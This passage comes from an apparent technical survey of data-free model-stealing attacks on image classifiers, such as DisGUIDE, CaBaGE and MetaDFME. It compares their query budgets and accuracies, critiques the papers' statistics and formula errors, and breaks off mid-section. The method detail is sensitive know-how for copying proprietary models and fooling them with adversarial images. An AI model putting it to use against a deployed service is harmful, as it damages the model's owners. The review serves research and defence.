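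The KnockoffNets results show that 4,000 borrowed photographs are of little use as queries on their own. They are much more useful for training a generator, which can then make any number of new images. Sun and colleagues also found that a plain GAN trained on proxy images, without their other losses, could fool the victim more often than DaST. Some of STDatav1's lead over the older attacks therefore comes from having real images.

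### Is CIFAR-100 too close to CIFAR-10?

The best CIFAR-10 results for DFMS-HL depend on CIFAR-100 images, which are arguably not "unrelated". Both data sets come from TinyImages, and even if their classes do not overlap, their images share a size and a general look. An attacker on a private classifier could not count on having images this similar to the training data.

Truong and colleagues' test of surrogate data sets (their term for proxy data) supports the objection. They queried CIFAR-10 and SVHN victims with at most 50,000 distinct images from each set, and trained the substitutes on soft labels without a generator. The accuracies were:

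| Images used as queries | CIFAR-10 victim (95.5%) | SVHN victim (96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | – |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

On the CIFAR-10 victim, CIFAR-100 images did almost as well as the victim's own training images. Truong and colleagues also blended CIFAR-10 images pixel by pixel with SVHN or MNIST images, and accuracy fell as the share of CIFAR-10 shrank. They conclude that similarity to the victim's data is critical when the task is complex.

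Similarity cannot be the whole explanation. Attacks using CIFAR-10 images copied the SVHN victim almost perfectly, while attacks using SVHN images copied the CIFAR-10 victim badly, even though the similarity between the two datasets is the same in both cases. This is partly because digits are an easier task. Photographs of animals and vehicles may also reveal more of the victim's behaviour because they vary more than those of house numbers. *Attackers Can Do Better* similarly advises attackers to look for more complex query data instead of a more complex substitute.

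With SVHN as the proxy, DFMS-HL reached 84.83% on CIFAR-10, 18 points more than Truong and colleagues got from SVHN images, even though it had only hard labels. But it also had 8 million queries, compared with their 50,000 distinct images, so the gain is not due to the generator alone. With CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, it reached 85.82%. The DFMS-HL paper names the victim for the SVHN test as ResNet-18 in one place and ResNet-34 in another, but the two gave similar results with synthetic shapes (85.92% and 84.51%).

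Proxy sets of house numbers, faces, drawn shapes and ten CIFAR-100 classes all led to accuracies of about 83% to 86% on the ResNet victims. The ten CIFAR-100 classes had no clear advantage over the others, despite sharing an origin with CIFAR-10. Only the 40-class proxy did clearly better, which suggests that variety matters more than origin. However, that proxy also has 20,000 images, compared with 5,000 in the ten-class proxy, and the experiment does not separate the effects of variety and size.

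The objection therefore applies to the last few points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Moving from synthetic shapes to 40 CIFAR-100 classes added 5 to 8 points for the ResNet victims and 7 to 10 for AlexNet. Some of that gain may come from the two datasets' shared origin, but most of the accuracy does not depend on it.

Using synthetic shapes also takes some outside knowledge. On the ResNet-18 victim, large shapes alone gave 80.34%, small shapes alone gave 56.30%, and a mix gave 85.92%. Sanyal and colleagues could compare these options on real test images, but an attacker without such images might have picked the wrong one.

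The reply is much weaker for a CIFAR-100 victim. Replacing CIFAR-10 images with synthetic shapes caused a 29-point drop, and Sanyal and colleagues report no result with photographs from a different collection. The drop could come from losing images similar to CIFAR-100's or from having no photographs at all. STDatav1's results favour the second explanation, at least for fooling the victim. With hard labels and scene photographs from outside TinyImages, it fooled the two CIFAR-100 victims about 60% of the time.

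## DisGUIDE, Dual Students and CaBaGE: learning from disagreement between substitutes

DFTA, IDEAL and DFMS-HL train the generator without querying the victim, but they give up DFME's aim of finding images on which the substitute is wrong. Three later attacks, DisGUIDE, Dual Students and CaBaGE, achieve much of that aim, also without using queries to train the generator. The attacker trains two substitutes on the same images and victim outputs, and trains the generator to make images on which the two disagree.

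In 2023, *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues) and *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, whose attack is called Dual Students, both presented the idea of learning from disagreement between substitutes. CaBaGE, a 2024 attack with the same lead author as DisGUIDE, extends it.

A poster by Rosenthal and colleagues gives the example of an image that one substitute classifies as a dog and the other as a cat. If the victim's answer is "cat", the first substitute is wrong. If it is "dog", the second is wrong, and if it is "car", both are, so at least one substitute can learn from any answer. Because the attacker owns both substitutes, it can compute their disagreement and its gradient exactly. The second substitute adds computation but no queries, because both train on the same answers.

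### How disagreement replaces the estimated gradient

This example uses an invented image with two pixel values and a victim with two classes, cat and dog. The table gives each network's probability for "cat" and how fast that probability changes with each pixel value.

| | Probability of "cat" | Slope for pixel 1 | Slope for pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute 1 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Substitute 2 | 0.50 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
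| Victim | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The attacker can compute everything in the first two rows. In the third, a query returns the probability but not the slopes.

DFME uses only substitute 1. Its gap to the victim is 0.05, and the gradient of that gap is (0.5 − 0.2, 0.1 − 0.3) = (0.3, −0.2). To estimate this gradient, the attacker queries the victim with the image and a copy shifted slightly in a random direction, say (0.6, 0.8). The gap grows by 0.02 per unit of distance in that direction, so the estimate is 2 × 0.02 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.024, 0.032). The estimate takes two queries, and its second component has the wrong sign.

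With two substitutes, the attacker subtracts the second row from the first, which gives a disagreement of 0.10 with gradient (0.8, −0.3) and uses no queries. Moving the image by a tenth of that gradient changes the two probabilities to 0.637 and 0.464, which widens the disagreement to 0.173. The victim's probability at the new image is 0.557, so the substitutes' errors have grown from 0.05 each to 0.080 and 0.093. The attacker now sends this image to the victim and trains both substitutes on the output.

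The example works so well partly because the victim lies between the two substitutes. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* gives the general relation, which is the triangle inequality:

$$\lVert S_1(x)-S_2(x)\rVert\;\le\;\lVert S_1(x)-V(x)\rVert+\lVert S_2(x)-V(x)\rVert .$$

The generator maximises the left side, the disagreement between the substitutes, which is a lower bound on their combined error. According to the paper, raising this bound ensures that one substitute moves further from the victim, but this holds only when the two sides are about equal. If the combined error is much larger than the disagreement, the generator can increase the disagreement while the combined error falls.

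The paper also compares gradient estimates with the exact gradient of a CIFAR-10 victim. The gradient from two substitutes was closer to the exact gradient than DFME's estimate was, for both label types and for both synthetic and real images.

### DisGUIDE's losses and replay

DisGUIDE's generator learns to reduce

$$L_G=-\frac{1}{BK}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{std}\big(S_{1,k}(x_j),\,S_{2,k}(x_j)\big)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k\log\bar p_k .$$

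The first term, the disagreement loss, takes the standard deviation of the substitutes' probabilities for each image and class. With two substitutes, this is proportional to the gap between their two probabilities. The second term is the class-diversity loss from DFMS-HL, with *p̄* averaged over the batch and over both substitutes. Its weight λ is 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for CIFAR-100.

Apart from small random effects in the software, the two substitutes disagree only because they start from different random weights.

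Each round updates the generator once and trains both substitutes on a batch of 256 new queries. It also trains them on three batches from a store of up to a million earlier images, as in MAZE's experience replay. Generator updates use no queries, so 20 million queries allow about 78,000 rounds, compared with about 11,000 in DFME.

In tests with 8 million soft-label queries on CIFAR-10, using five replay batches per round instead of one raised accuracy from 92.3% to 93.7% but increased the running time from 7 to 15 hours. The size of the replay store had little effect on accuracy, which was 93.06% with 50,000 images and 93.36% with a million.

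For soft labels, DisGUIDE trains the substitutes with the cross-entropy between the target's probabilities and their own. This gives the substitutes the same gradient as the KL divergence, which lowered DFME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11 points, yet DisGUIDE reaches 94%. Like the DFMS-SL results, this suggests that KL's fading gradient hurt DFME through its generator.

### DisGUIDE's accuracy

Rosenthal and colleagues ran each experiment five times and give 95% confidence intervals. The figures for DFME and DFMS come from the papers that introduced those attacks. The DFMS figures are for synthetic shapes.

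| | Query budget | DFME | DFMS | DisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft labels | 20 million | 88.10% | 91.24% | 94.02% ± 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, hard labels | 8 million | – | 84.51% | 87.93% ± 1.74 |
| CIFAR-100, soft labels | 10 million | – | – | 69.47% ± 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100, hard labels | 10 million | – | 43.56% | 62.04% ± 1.03 |

The victims scored about 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on CIFAR-100. The last row uses a ResNet-18 for both victim and substitutes, to match the DFMS experiment. With a ResNet-34 victim, the accuracy was 58.72%.

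DisGUIDE's figures come from combining its two substitutes by adding their probabilities. Combining them accounts for little of DisGUIDE's lead, since the substitutes on their own averaged 93.95% and 87.33% on CIFAR-10, and 68.84% and 60.55% on CIFAR-100.

The 18-point gain on CIFAR-100 with hard labels is by far the largest. But with hard labels, real photographs still help more than disagreement. Using photographs, DFMS-HL reaches at best 72.83% on CIFAR-100 and 92.06% on CIFAR-10, both well above DisGUIDE's results. With soft labels on CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE matches the best DFMS result (93.96%) without photographs.

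Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) did not fully reproduce DisGUIDE's hard-label results. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, they reran it with 10 million hard-label queries and got accuracies of 81.82% on CIFAR-10 and 50.21% on CIFAR-100. During the CIFAR-10 run, accuracy swung from 51.43% at 7.4 million queries to 74.10% at 8.8 million. An attacker without real test images could not tell when to stop.

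Nguyen and colleagues point to a difference in set-up. They say DisGUIDE's experiments scaled the victim's images to between −1 and 1, the range of the generator's output, although an attacker would rarely know the victim's input range. Their own experiments left this scaling out. DisGUIDE's appendix reports that knowing how the victim normalises its inputs made almost no difference (93.45% with this knowledge, 93.36% without), but it gives this comparison only for soft labels. Nguyen and colleagues also list a generator learning rate of 0.1, a thousand times DisGUIDE's. If they used that rate for the DisGUIDE rerun too, scaling may not be the whole explanation.

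### Where the 64.95% saving comes from

Rosenthal and colleagues claim that DisGUIDE needs up to 64.95% fewer queries than the previous best attack. To compute this, they recorded when DisGUIDE first reached the other attacks' published accuracies, and compared that query count with the other attacks' full budgets:

| | Accuracy to match | Other attack's budget | DisGUIDE's queries | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
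| DFME, CIFAR-10, soft labels | 88.10% | 20 million | 3.13 million | 84.35% |
| DFMS, CIFAR-10, soft labels | 91.24% | 20 million | 7.01 million | 64.95% |
| DFMS, CIFAR-10, hard labels | 84.51% | 8 million | 4.02 million | 49.75% |
| DFMS, CIFAR-100, hard labels | 43.56% | 10 million | 3.87 million | 61.30% |

The headline saving is therefore (20 − 7.01)/20, or about 65%, for soft labels on CIFAR-10. The saving over DFME is larger, but DFME was no longer the best attack.

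This way of counting queries favours DisGUIDE. DFMS may have come close to 91.24% well before its budget ran out, whereas DisGUIDE's count stops when it first crosses that level, even if its accuracy then drops. The uncertainty of ±16.25 points that Rosenthal and colleagues give for the saving also looks like a mistake, because their interval of ±1.30 million queries is 16.25% of 8 million but only 6.5% of 20 million.

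Even with these reservations, the saving in queries is probably large, because DisGUIDE matched DFME in less than a sixth of its budget and DFME was still improving at 20 million queries. The attack is still expensive. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a cost of up to $100,000 for 20 million queries, and at that price 7 million would come to about $35,000.

### Dual Students: disagreement without the extras

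Dual Students keeps DFME's schedule of five substitute updates per generator update and uses the ℓ<sub>1</sub> distance between the substitutes' outputs as the generator's objective. It trains the substitutes with ℓ<sub>1</sub> loss on soft labels and cross-entropy on hard labels. It has no class-diversity loss or replay.

With the same schedule as DFME but no queries for the generator, each round takes 5/7 of DFME's queries. Any saving beyond 29% must therefore come from more useful images. The supplement reports how many soft-label queries each attack needed on CIFAR-10:

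| Accuracy reached | DFME | Dual Students | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.89 million | 3.57 million | 27% |
| 80% | 7.02 million | 5.54 million | 21% |
| 85% | 11.56 million | 6.43 million | 44% |

Up to 80% accuracy, leaving out the generator queries could account for the entire saving. Only the last row suggests that the images themselves were better, and these counts were read from a single graph.

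Dual Students depends heavily on the number of substitute updates per generator update, reaching 66.59% with one, 91.34% with five and 76.05% with ten. DisGUIDE makes four substitute updates per generator update, but three of them reuse stored images. It can therefore update the generator after every batch of queries, while Dual Students does so after every five batches. This may be one reason DisGUIDE needs fewer queries.

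The table shows accuracies for a ResNet-34 victim and ResNet-18 substitutes, mostly with 20 million queries. The researchers reran DFMS on their own victim. For the last row, they used Dual Students to fine-tune a fully trained DFMS substitute with another million queries.

| | CIFAR-10, soft | CIFAR-10, hard | CIFAR-100, soft | CIFAR-100, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 88.10% | 68.40% | 26.46% | 6.91% |
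| DFMS | 88.51% | 79.61% | 44.86% | 35.78% |
| Dual Students | 91.34% | 78.72% | 45.32% | 9.77% |
| DFMS, then Dual Students | 89.38% | 85.06% | 50.98% | 36.38% |

The supplement lists soft-label DFMS at 83.02% instead of 88.51%, and the DFMS paper reported 91.24%. Dual Students' lead on CIFAR-10 with soft labels therefore ranges from 0.1 to 8 points, depending on which DFMS figure is used.

With hard labels on CIFAR-100, disagreement alone works very poorly. Dual Students reached 9.77%, while DisGUIDE reached 58.72% on a ResNet-34 victim with half the queries. Dual Students reports that some CIFAR-100 classes hardly ever appeared among the generator's images and suggests adding a loss to balance the classes. DisGUIDE has such a loss and also uses replay, so these additions seem to matter as much as the disagreement loss when there are many classes.

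### How well Dual Students' copies fool the victim

Rosenthal and colleagues measured only accuracy, but *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* also reports success rates on CIFAR-10. The perturbation bound was 3/255, because at larger bounds the attacks approached 100% and became hard to tell apart. That saturation also makes DFTA's 99% at 8/255 less informative than it looks. With PGD, the results were:

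| Source of the gradients | Untargeted, soft | Untargeted, hard | Targeted, soft | Targeted, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 83.59% | 54.71% | 51.97% | 31.49% |
| DFMS | 81.97% | 72.40% | 52.64% | 39.95% |
| Dual Students | 91.04% | 62.21% | 61.96% | 33.39% |
| DFMS, then Dual Students | 81.04% | 73.08% | 51.38% | 42.53% |

Dual Students is the best choice with soft labels, but with hard labels, DFMS has an untargeted success rate 10 points higher. Accuracy is again a poor guide to attack success. The two hard-label copies are almost equally accurate, and fine-tuning the DFMS copy raised its accuracy by more than 5 points but its untargeted success rate by less than one point.

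Untargeted attacks built on a network trained on the victim's real training images succeeded only 55.01% of the time, which fits the pattern that DaST and *Delving into Data* reported. With the victim's own gradients, PGD reached 96.78%, but the one-step FGSM reached just 45.00%, less than the 62.35% from the soft-label Dual Students copy. Dual Students suggests that the victim's gradients are noisier and that a single step suffers more from the noise.

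For these attacks, they used whichever of the two substitutes was more accurate on real test images.

### What CaBaGE adds

CaBaGE keeps DisGUIDE's pair of substitutes and its generator loss, and makes three changes to how the attacker produces, selects and reuses images.

Eight generators each make an eighth of every batch. If one collapses to a few kinds of image, the others still supply variety, and one can cover classes that another neglects. The total number of images stays the same, so the running time hardly changes.

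**Selective querying.** The attacker sends the victim only 250 of the 1,000 candidate images the generators make. It picks an equal number from each class the substitutes predict, starting with the images they disagree on most. If a class has too few candidates, the attacker fills half of the empty places with the remaining images that cause the most disagreement and the other half at random.

**Class-balanced, difficulty-weighted replay.** The attacker uses the victim's labels to sort queried images into a separate store for each class, and draws equally from all the stores. When a store is full, new images tend to replace those on which the substitutes have a low loss. Each round includes 12 replay batches, compared with three in DisGUIDE.

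CaBaGE also works without knowing how many classes the victim has. In this class-agnostic setting, the attacker adds an output to the substitutes each time the victim returns a new label. The attacker also sets the weight of the class-diversity loss to 4/(10 + *K*), where *K* is the number of classes seen so far. The weight is 0.2 for ten classes and 0.036 for a hundred, close to the values in DisGUIDE.

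Not knowing the number of classes matters only with hard labels. *CaBaGe* and the Dual Students paper both claim to be the first to study this setting, though Wang and colleagues had already raised it in *DST*. Dual Students' version reached 74.95% on CIFAR-10, about 4 points less than when the number of classes was known. The substitute can never predict a class that no query has uncovered.

### CaBaGE with small and large budgets

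With small budgets and hard labels, the accuracies on the two CIFAR data sets were:

| Data set and budget | Victim | Victim's accuracy | IDEAL, corrected | DisGUIDE | CaBaGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 250,000 | AlexNet | 84.76% | 25.50% | 24.73% | 33.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 250,000 | ResNet-34 | 93.85% | 20.40% | 18.05% | 26.03% |
| CIFAR-100, 2 million | AlexNet | 63.38% | 6.17% | 24.45% | 33.09% |
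| CIFAR-100, 2 million | ResNet-34 | 77.52% | 7.94% | 32.65% | 43.75% |

CaBaGE does best in every comparison, but a CIFAR-10 substitute with 26% or 33% accuracy is of little use as a replacement for the victim model.

The IDEAL column is surprising because IDEAL's own paper reports 68.82% on CIFAR-10 for the same budget and type of victim. According to *CaBaGe*, IDEAL's published code queries the victim with flipped and shifted versions of each image but counts them as one query. Each CIFAR image has 162 possible versions, so the true total could reach 40 million queries. The corrected runs remove these versions, which may be too harsh because the attacker could still have trained on them using the original image's label. Even so, IDEAL's 68.82% is no longer good evidence that 250,000 queries are enough to copy a CIFAR-10 victim.

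Part of CaBaGE's lead over DisGUIDE comes from its extra replay. When DisGUIDE also had 12 replay batches per round, it reached 22.04% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 and 34.71% on the CIFAR-100 one. That closed about half of the gap on CIFAR-10 but only about a fifth of it on CIFAR-100. Adding CaBaGE's changes one after another gave:

| Victim | DisGUIDE, 12 replay batches | + balanced replay | + eight generators | + selective querying |
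|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 26.25% | 30.09% | 35.66% | 33.23% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 22.04% | 28.78% | 28.25% | 26.34% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 25.22% | 25.74% | 34.68% | 33.09% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 34.71% | 38.99% | 43.00% | 43.75% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 13.70% | 12.15% | 18.02% | 15.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | 9.68% | 9.98% | 13.43% | 11.98% |

The paper concludes that all three changes improve accuracy, but selective querying lowered average accuracy on five of these six victims. The eight generators brought the most consistent gains.

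With DisGUIDE's larger budgets, CaBaGE's improvement on CIFAR-10 was small. It reached 94.36% with soft labels and 89.28% with hard labels. On CIFAR-100, it reached 75.96% with soft labels, only 1.6 points below the victim's accuracy, and 64.45% with hard labels. The hard-label result should be compared with DisGUIDE's 58.72%, not its 62.04%, because the victim was a ResNet-34.

CaBaGE matched DisGUIDE's soft-label result on CIFAR-100 with 2.43 million queries instead of 10 million. For soft labels, it also switches to a squared-error loss on logits recovered with DFME's method. The ablations do not test that change, so some of the soft-label gain may come from the loss.

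### Errors that both substitutes share

If the victim gives "cat" a probability of 0.80 and both substitutes give 0.50, both substitutes are wrong but their disagreement is zero, so the disagreement loss doesn't push the generator toward such an image. Such shared errors are likely because the substitutes learn from the same images and labels and usually have the same architecture. Both also lack information about the victim wherever the generator has made no images.

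Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the substitutes could end up agreeing completely on wrong answers. They did not see this happen, but suggest starting again with new random weights if it does. A result in *CaBaGe* looks very much like this failure. On MNIST, with 25,000 queries and a simple fully connected victim, DisGUIDE scored 11.35% in every run, even with the additional replay. The digit 1 makes up exactly 11.35% of MNIST's test images, so the two substitutes together were evidently classifying everything as a 1. Balanced replay raised the accuracy to 48.58%, and the full CaBaGE attack reached 54.94%.

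In principle, DFME avoids this blind spot because its generator is trained on disagreement between the substitute and the victim. So far, though, attacks have done better with an exact gradient that misses some errors than with DFME's rough estimate of one that covers them all.

Querying the victim on an image does reveal when both substitutes make the same mistake. CaBaGE's replay keeps images with a high loss, including those on which the substitutes share a mistake, but it cannot help with images that the generator never makes. *KOEnsAttack* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that generators trained on disagreement do not explore the full range of possible images, and it trains the two networks to learn different things from the victim.

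## QEDG, MetaDFME and KOEnsAttack: making each synthetic image more useful

A hard-label query returns a single class, so how much the attacker learns from it depends heavily on the image. CaBaGE therefore generates four images for each one the attacker sends. Four attacks published in 2025 change the images themselves or how the attacker uses the victim's outputs. QEDG and KOEnsAttack look for images on which the substitute's prediction is uncertain or two substitutes' predictions differ. An attack by Wei and colleagues makes the images more varied, and MetaDFME keeps successive batches similar enough for the substitute to retain what it has learned.

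### QEDG: images near several boundaries

Pei and colleagues designed QEDG (query efficient data generation) for hard labels. They criticised DFTA and IDEAL for making images that the substitute already classifies with confidence. To prevent this, they train QEDG's generator with two losses. The harmony loss pushes images towards regions where several of the substitute's classes meet, and the diversity loss spreads out the images within each class.

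A simple calculation shows why several classes are better than two. If the substitute's probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>K</sub>* for an image were a fair forecast of the victim's label, the expected information in that label would be

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log_2 p_k\ \text{bits}.$$

An image that the substitute classifies as a cat with 98% probability and a dog with 2% would yield 0.14 bits. An even split between cat and dog would yield 1 bit, and an even split among four classes would yield 2 bits. By this measure, one query on an image split evenly among four classes would yield as much as about 14 queries on images that the substitute already classifies confidently.

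Early in an attack, however, the substitute's probabilities are a poor guide to the victim's outputs. The substitute's decision boundaries may still be far from the victim's, so the victim may give the same label to a whole batch of images that lie near the substitute's boundaries. The diversity loss should reduce this risk, because varied images are less likely to all fall on the same side of the victim's boundaries.

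QEDG also gets more training material from each answer. It builds on *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023), in which the attacker trains a temporary generator for each batch, stores the images in a memory bank and discards the generator. QEDG stores the victim's labels with the images, so the attacker can create more training examples from them without querying the victim again.

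IDEAL's published code produces 162 flipped and shifted versions of each CIFAR image. If an attacker gave all the versions the original image's label instead of querying the target model with each one, 30,000 answers from the model could provide up to 4.86 million training images.

Any label the attacker assigns without a query is a guess at how the victim would classify the image. The guess is most reliable when the original image lies far from a decision boundary, because a small change is then unlikely to move it into another class. QEDG's harmony loss places images near boundaries, which partly conflicts with its labeling of images without queries. The extra images probably help only if the changes are small or most of the guessed labels are right.

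Pei and colleagues tested QEDG on CIFAR-10 with 30,000 hard-label queries, fewer than the number of CIFAR-10 training images and about 0.4% of DisGUIDE's hard-label budget. They measured substitute accuracy, agreement and attack success rate, and used a theoretical analysis to argue that agreement is the more accurate measure of how similar the substitute is to the target. They report that QEDG outperformed earlier attacks while using fewer queries, on five data sets and on a real machine-learning service.

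### Wei and colleagues: variety beyond class balance

Wei, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Power of Diversity* that existing generators do not make varied enough images, especially when the victim is complex or covers a wide range of images. They name information entropy as one of the constraints, probably referring to the class-balance term that Zhang and colleagues used in DFTA and that many later attacks use.

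That term measures only how a batch divides among the classes. Suppose a batch of 250 images consists of 25 copies each of ten pictures, one for each CIFAR-10 class. The classes are balanced, so the term is at its minimum, but the attacker would learn no more from 250 queries than from ten.

Wei and colleagues make three changes. They feed the generator text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words or phrases, with similar lists for similar meanings. This is to cover a wider range of images. They also make the generator compete with itself during training to spread the images further apart, and they add heterogeneity excitation, which is meant to overcome the limits of information entropy.

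They report untargeted success rates 14% higher than the best earlier attack on CIFAR-10 and 7% higher on Tiny ImageNet. Text embeddings normally come from a model already trained on large amounts of text, and sometimes on images too. If that is true here, the attack uses outside knowledge even though it needs no photographs, so, as with proxy images, it is unclear whether "data-free" is the right term.

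### MetaDFME: keeping successive batches alike

When Nguyen and colleagues reran DisGUIDE, the substitute's accuracy rose and fell during the attack. They suggest that this happens because the generator's images keep changing. Each generator update changes the kind of image the substitute trains on, and learning the new kind can undo some of what it learned from the old. Accuracy oscillated even though the rerun used experience replay, which is meant to prevent this loss.

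MetaDFME keeps DisGUIDE's pair of substitutes and its generator losses, but changes how the generator learns by borrowing from meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt to a new task in a few steps. In each round, the new task is to make images on which the current substitutes disagree.

The attacker keeps a base generator with parameters θ. In each round, they copy it and train the copy for *p* steps on the generator loss *L<sub>G</sub>*:

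$$\theta^{(0)}=\theta,\qquad \theta^{(j)}=\theta^{(j-1)}-\alpha\,\nabla L_G\big(\theta^{(j-1)}\big),\quad j=1,\dots,p .$$

The adapted copy, with parameters θ<sup>(*p*)</sup>, makes the images for that round's queries. The attacker then moves the base generator some way towards the copy:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\epsilon\big(\theta^{(p)}-\theta\big).$$

The next round starts from the base generator again. Changes that recur in many rounds therefore build up in the base generator, while changes that suited only one round's substitutes mostly disappear. The exact gradient for the base generator would require second derivatives, so Nguyen and colleagues approximate it with this update, which comes from a method called Reptile and takes less computation. None of these steps requires querying the target classifier.

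It is unclear how far the base generator moves. Nguyen and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.1, which in the formula would move it a tenth of the way to the copy. But they also say they train the generator with Adam, which rescales gradients and can change each parameter by roughly the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. The two adaptation steps use a learning rate of 0.0001, so with Adam the base generator could move hundreds of times further than the copy did, which would hardly keep the images stable.

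Nguyen and colleagues compared MetaDFME with DisGUIDE using 10 million hard-label queries on each of the two CIFAR data sets. They measured the substitute's accuracy throughout each attack and averaged the readings over each quarter of the budget, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Part of the budget | CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE | CIFAR-10, MetaDFME | CIFAR-100, DisGUIDE | CIFAR-100, MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
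| First quarter | 41.90% ± 3.48 | 54.39% ± 5.50 | 12.94% ± 1.71 | 21.76% ± 3.27 |
| Second quarter | 61.20% ± 2.01 | 76.37% ± 0.46 | 27.39% ± 1.63 | 45.35% ± 0.63 |
| Third quarter | 73.40% ± 0.80 | 81.52% ± 0.25 | 38.21% ± 0.63 | 53.46% ± 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 80.94% ± 0.73 | 82.95% ± 0.35 | 46.47% ± 0.78 | 55.54% ± 0.18 |
| Final accuracy | 81.82% | 85.24% | 50.21% | 56.42% |

MetaDFME learns much faster in the first half of the attack, reaching 75% on CIFAR-10 after about 2 million queries. It is less steady than DisGUIDE in the first quarter, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the base generator still learning features that stay useful from round to round.

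The intervals describe the average of many readings, so they understate how much single readings vary. Nguyen and colleagues took a reading every 200 rounds, or about 49 per quarter. If they treated these readings as independent, the standard deviation in the last quarter on CIFAR-10 was about 2.6 points for DisGUIDE and 1.2 for MetaDFME. An attacker who stopped at a random moment in that quarter would therefore lose little with either attack. DisGUIDE averaged 73.40% in that quarter, so the drop to 51.43% that Nguyen and colleagues use to illustrate the problem must have been isolated.

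Final accuracy exaggerates MetaDFME's lead on CIFAR-10. The gap is 3.4 points at the end but only 2.0 points on average over the last quarter. The number of adaptation steps can also change the order:

| Adaptation steps | Final CIFAR-10 accuracy | Duration of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.00% | 3.7 hours |
| 2 | 85.24% | 4.4 hours |
| 5 | 83.22% | 6.5 hours |

With one step, MetaDFME finished slightly below DisGUIDE. Nguyen and colleagues say the accuracy curves for the three settings hardly differ over the whole attack, so some of the variation in the table is probably chance. The evidence for MetaDFME is stronger on CIFAR-100, where it led by 9 points on average in the last quarter.

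The comparison also depends on the DisGUIDE rerun, because Rosenthal and colleagues originally reported higher accuracies for DisGUIDE on both data sets than MetaDFME reached. The different input scaling may have made Nguyen and colleagues' tests harder for every attack. If so, MetaDFME might also do better under the original conditions, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

They acknowledge that they do not yet know exactly what the base generator learns, or whether every data set has lasting features of this kind. It would be useful to compare MetaDFME with a generator that simply learns more slowly. Nguyen and colleagues varied both learning rates in shorter runs of 2 million queries, and the worst combination was a fast-changing copy with a slow base generator. The settings therefore matter, but these runs don't separate the benefit of meta-learning from that of slower change.

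### KOEnsAttack: moving each image by gradient steps

MetaDFME still relies on the generator to find images on which the substitutes disagree. Yang and colleagues argue that a generator cannot fully explore the possible images this way, especially when it also has to balance the classes. Their attack, KOEnsAttack, trains the generator only with a class-diversity loss, then adjusts the pixels of each generated image to increase the disagreement, a step called sample hardness enhancement.

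The adjustment resembles BIM, but it seeks an image that two substitutes classify differently rather than one that a classifier gets wrong. For a generated image *x*<sup>0</sup>, the attacker computes how the substitutes' disagreement changes with each pixel, moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that increases the disagreement, and repeats this for *T* steps. The attacker owns both substitutes, so these steps need no queries to the victim, which labels only the finished image.

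In DisGUIDE, every image comes from the same generator parameters, so a change that improves one image may make another worse. KOEnsAttack's gradient steps adapt each image separately. They still depend on the two substitutes differing somewhere near the starting image, so errors that both substitutes share remain a problem. Yang and colleagues use a VGG-13 and an Inception-v3, two quite different convolutional networks, which should share fewer errors than two networks of the same design.

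The class-diversity loss in Yang and colleagues' paper differs from the one in DisGUIDE. DisGUIDE averages the substitutes' probabilities over the whole batch and then computes the entropy, so it rewards a batch that contains every class. The formula printed in the paper computes each image's entropy separately and then averages the results. If the only classes are cat and dog, a batch with one certain cat and one certain dog is perfectly balanced, but the printed formula gives it the worst possible score because neither image is ambiguous.

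Taken literally, the printed loss would make every image ambiguous among all classes, which is closer to QEDG's aim. Nguyen and colleagues print a similar formula for MetaDFME, but their text describes a batch average. Both formulas may have been meant as DisGUIDE's version.

### The sign of the discrepancy loss

There is a more serious problem with the formulas for the gradient steps. Yang and colleagues define the discrepancy loss as the cosine similarity between the two substitutes' outputs, and then add its gradient to the image:

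$$L_{\mathrm{dis}}=\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\cos\big(S_1(x_j),S_2(x_j)\big),\qquad x^{t+1}=x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{t}}L_{\mathrm{dis}}\big).$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction and lower otherwise. If one substitute gives cat and dog probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other gives 0.2 and 0.8, the similarity is 0.47. Yang and colleagues say they want the substitutes to disagree, but the update as printed adds the gradient, as does their pseudocode, which raises the similarity and makes the substitutes agree.

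A minus sign in either formula would fix this. The text describes "reversed gradients" and images that the two networks classify differently, so the code probably subtracts the gradient or uses the negative of the similarity. The large improvement from the steps also suggests that the error is in the formulas rather than the experiments, though only the code could confirm it. Implementing the attack from the paper alone would produce images that both substitutes classify alike.

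### Training the substitutes to differ

The second part of KOEnsAttack, knowledge orthogonalisation, changes how the substitutes learn. Both learn the victim's hard labels with the usual cross-entropy loss. A further loss compares their logits for all the classes that the victim did not choose:

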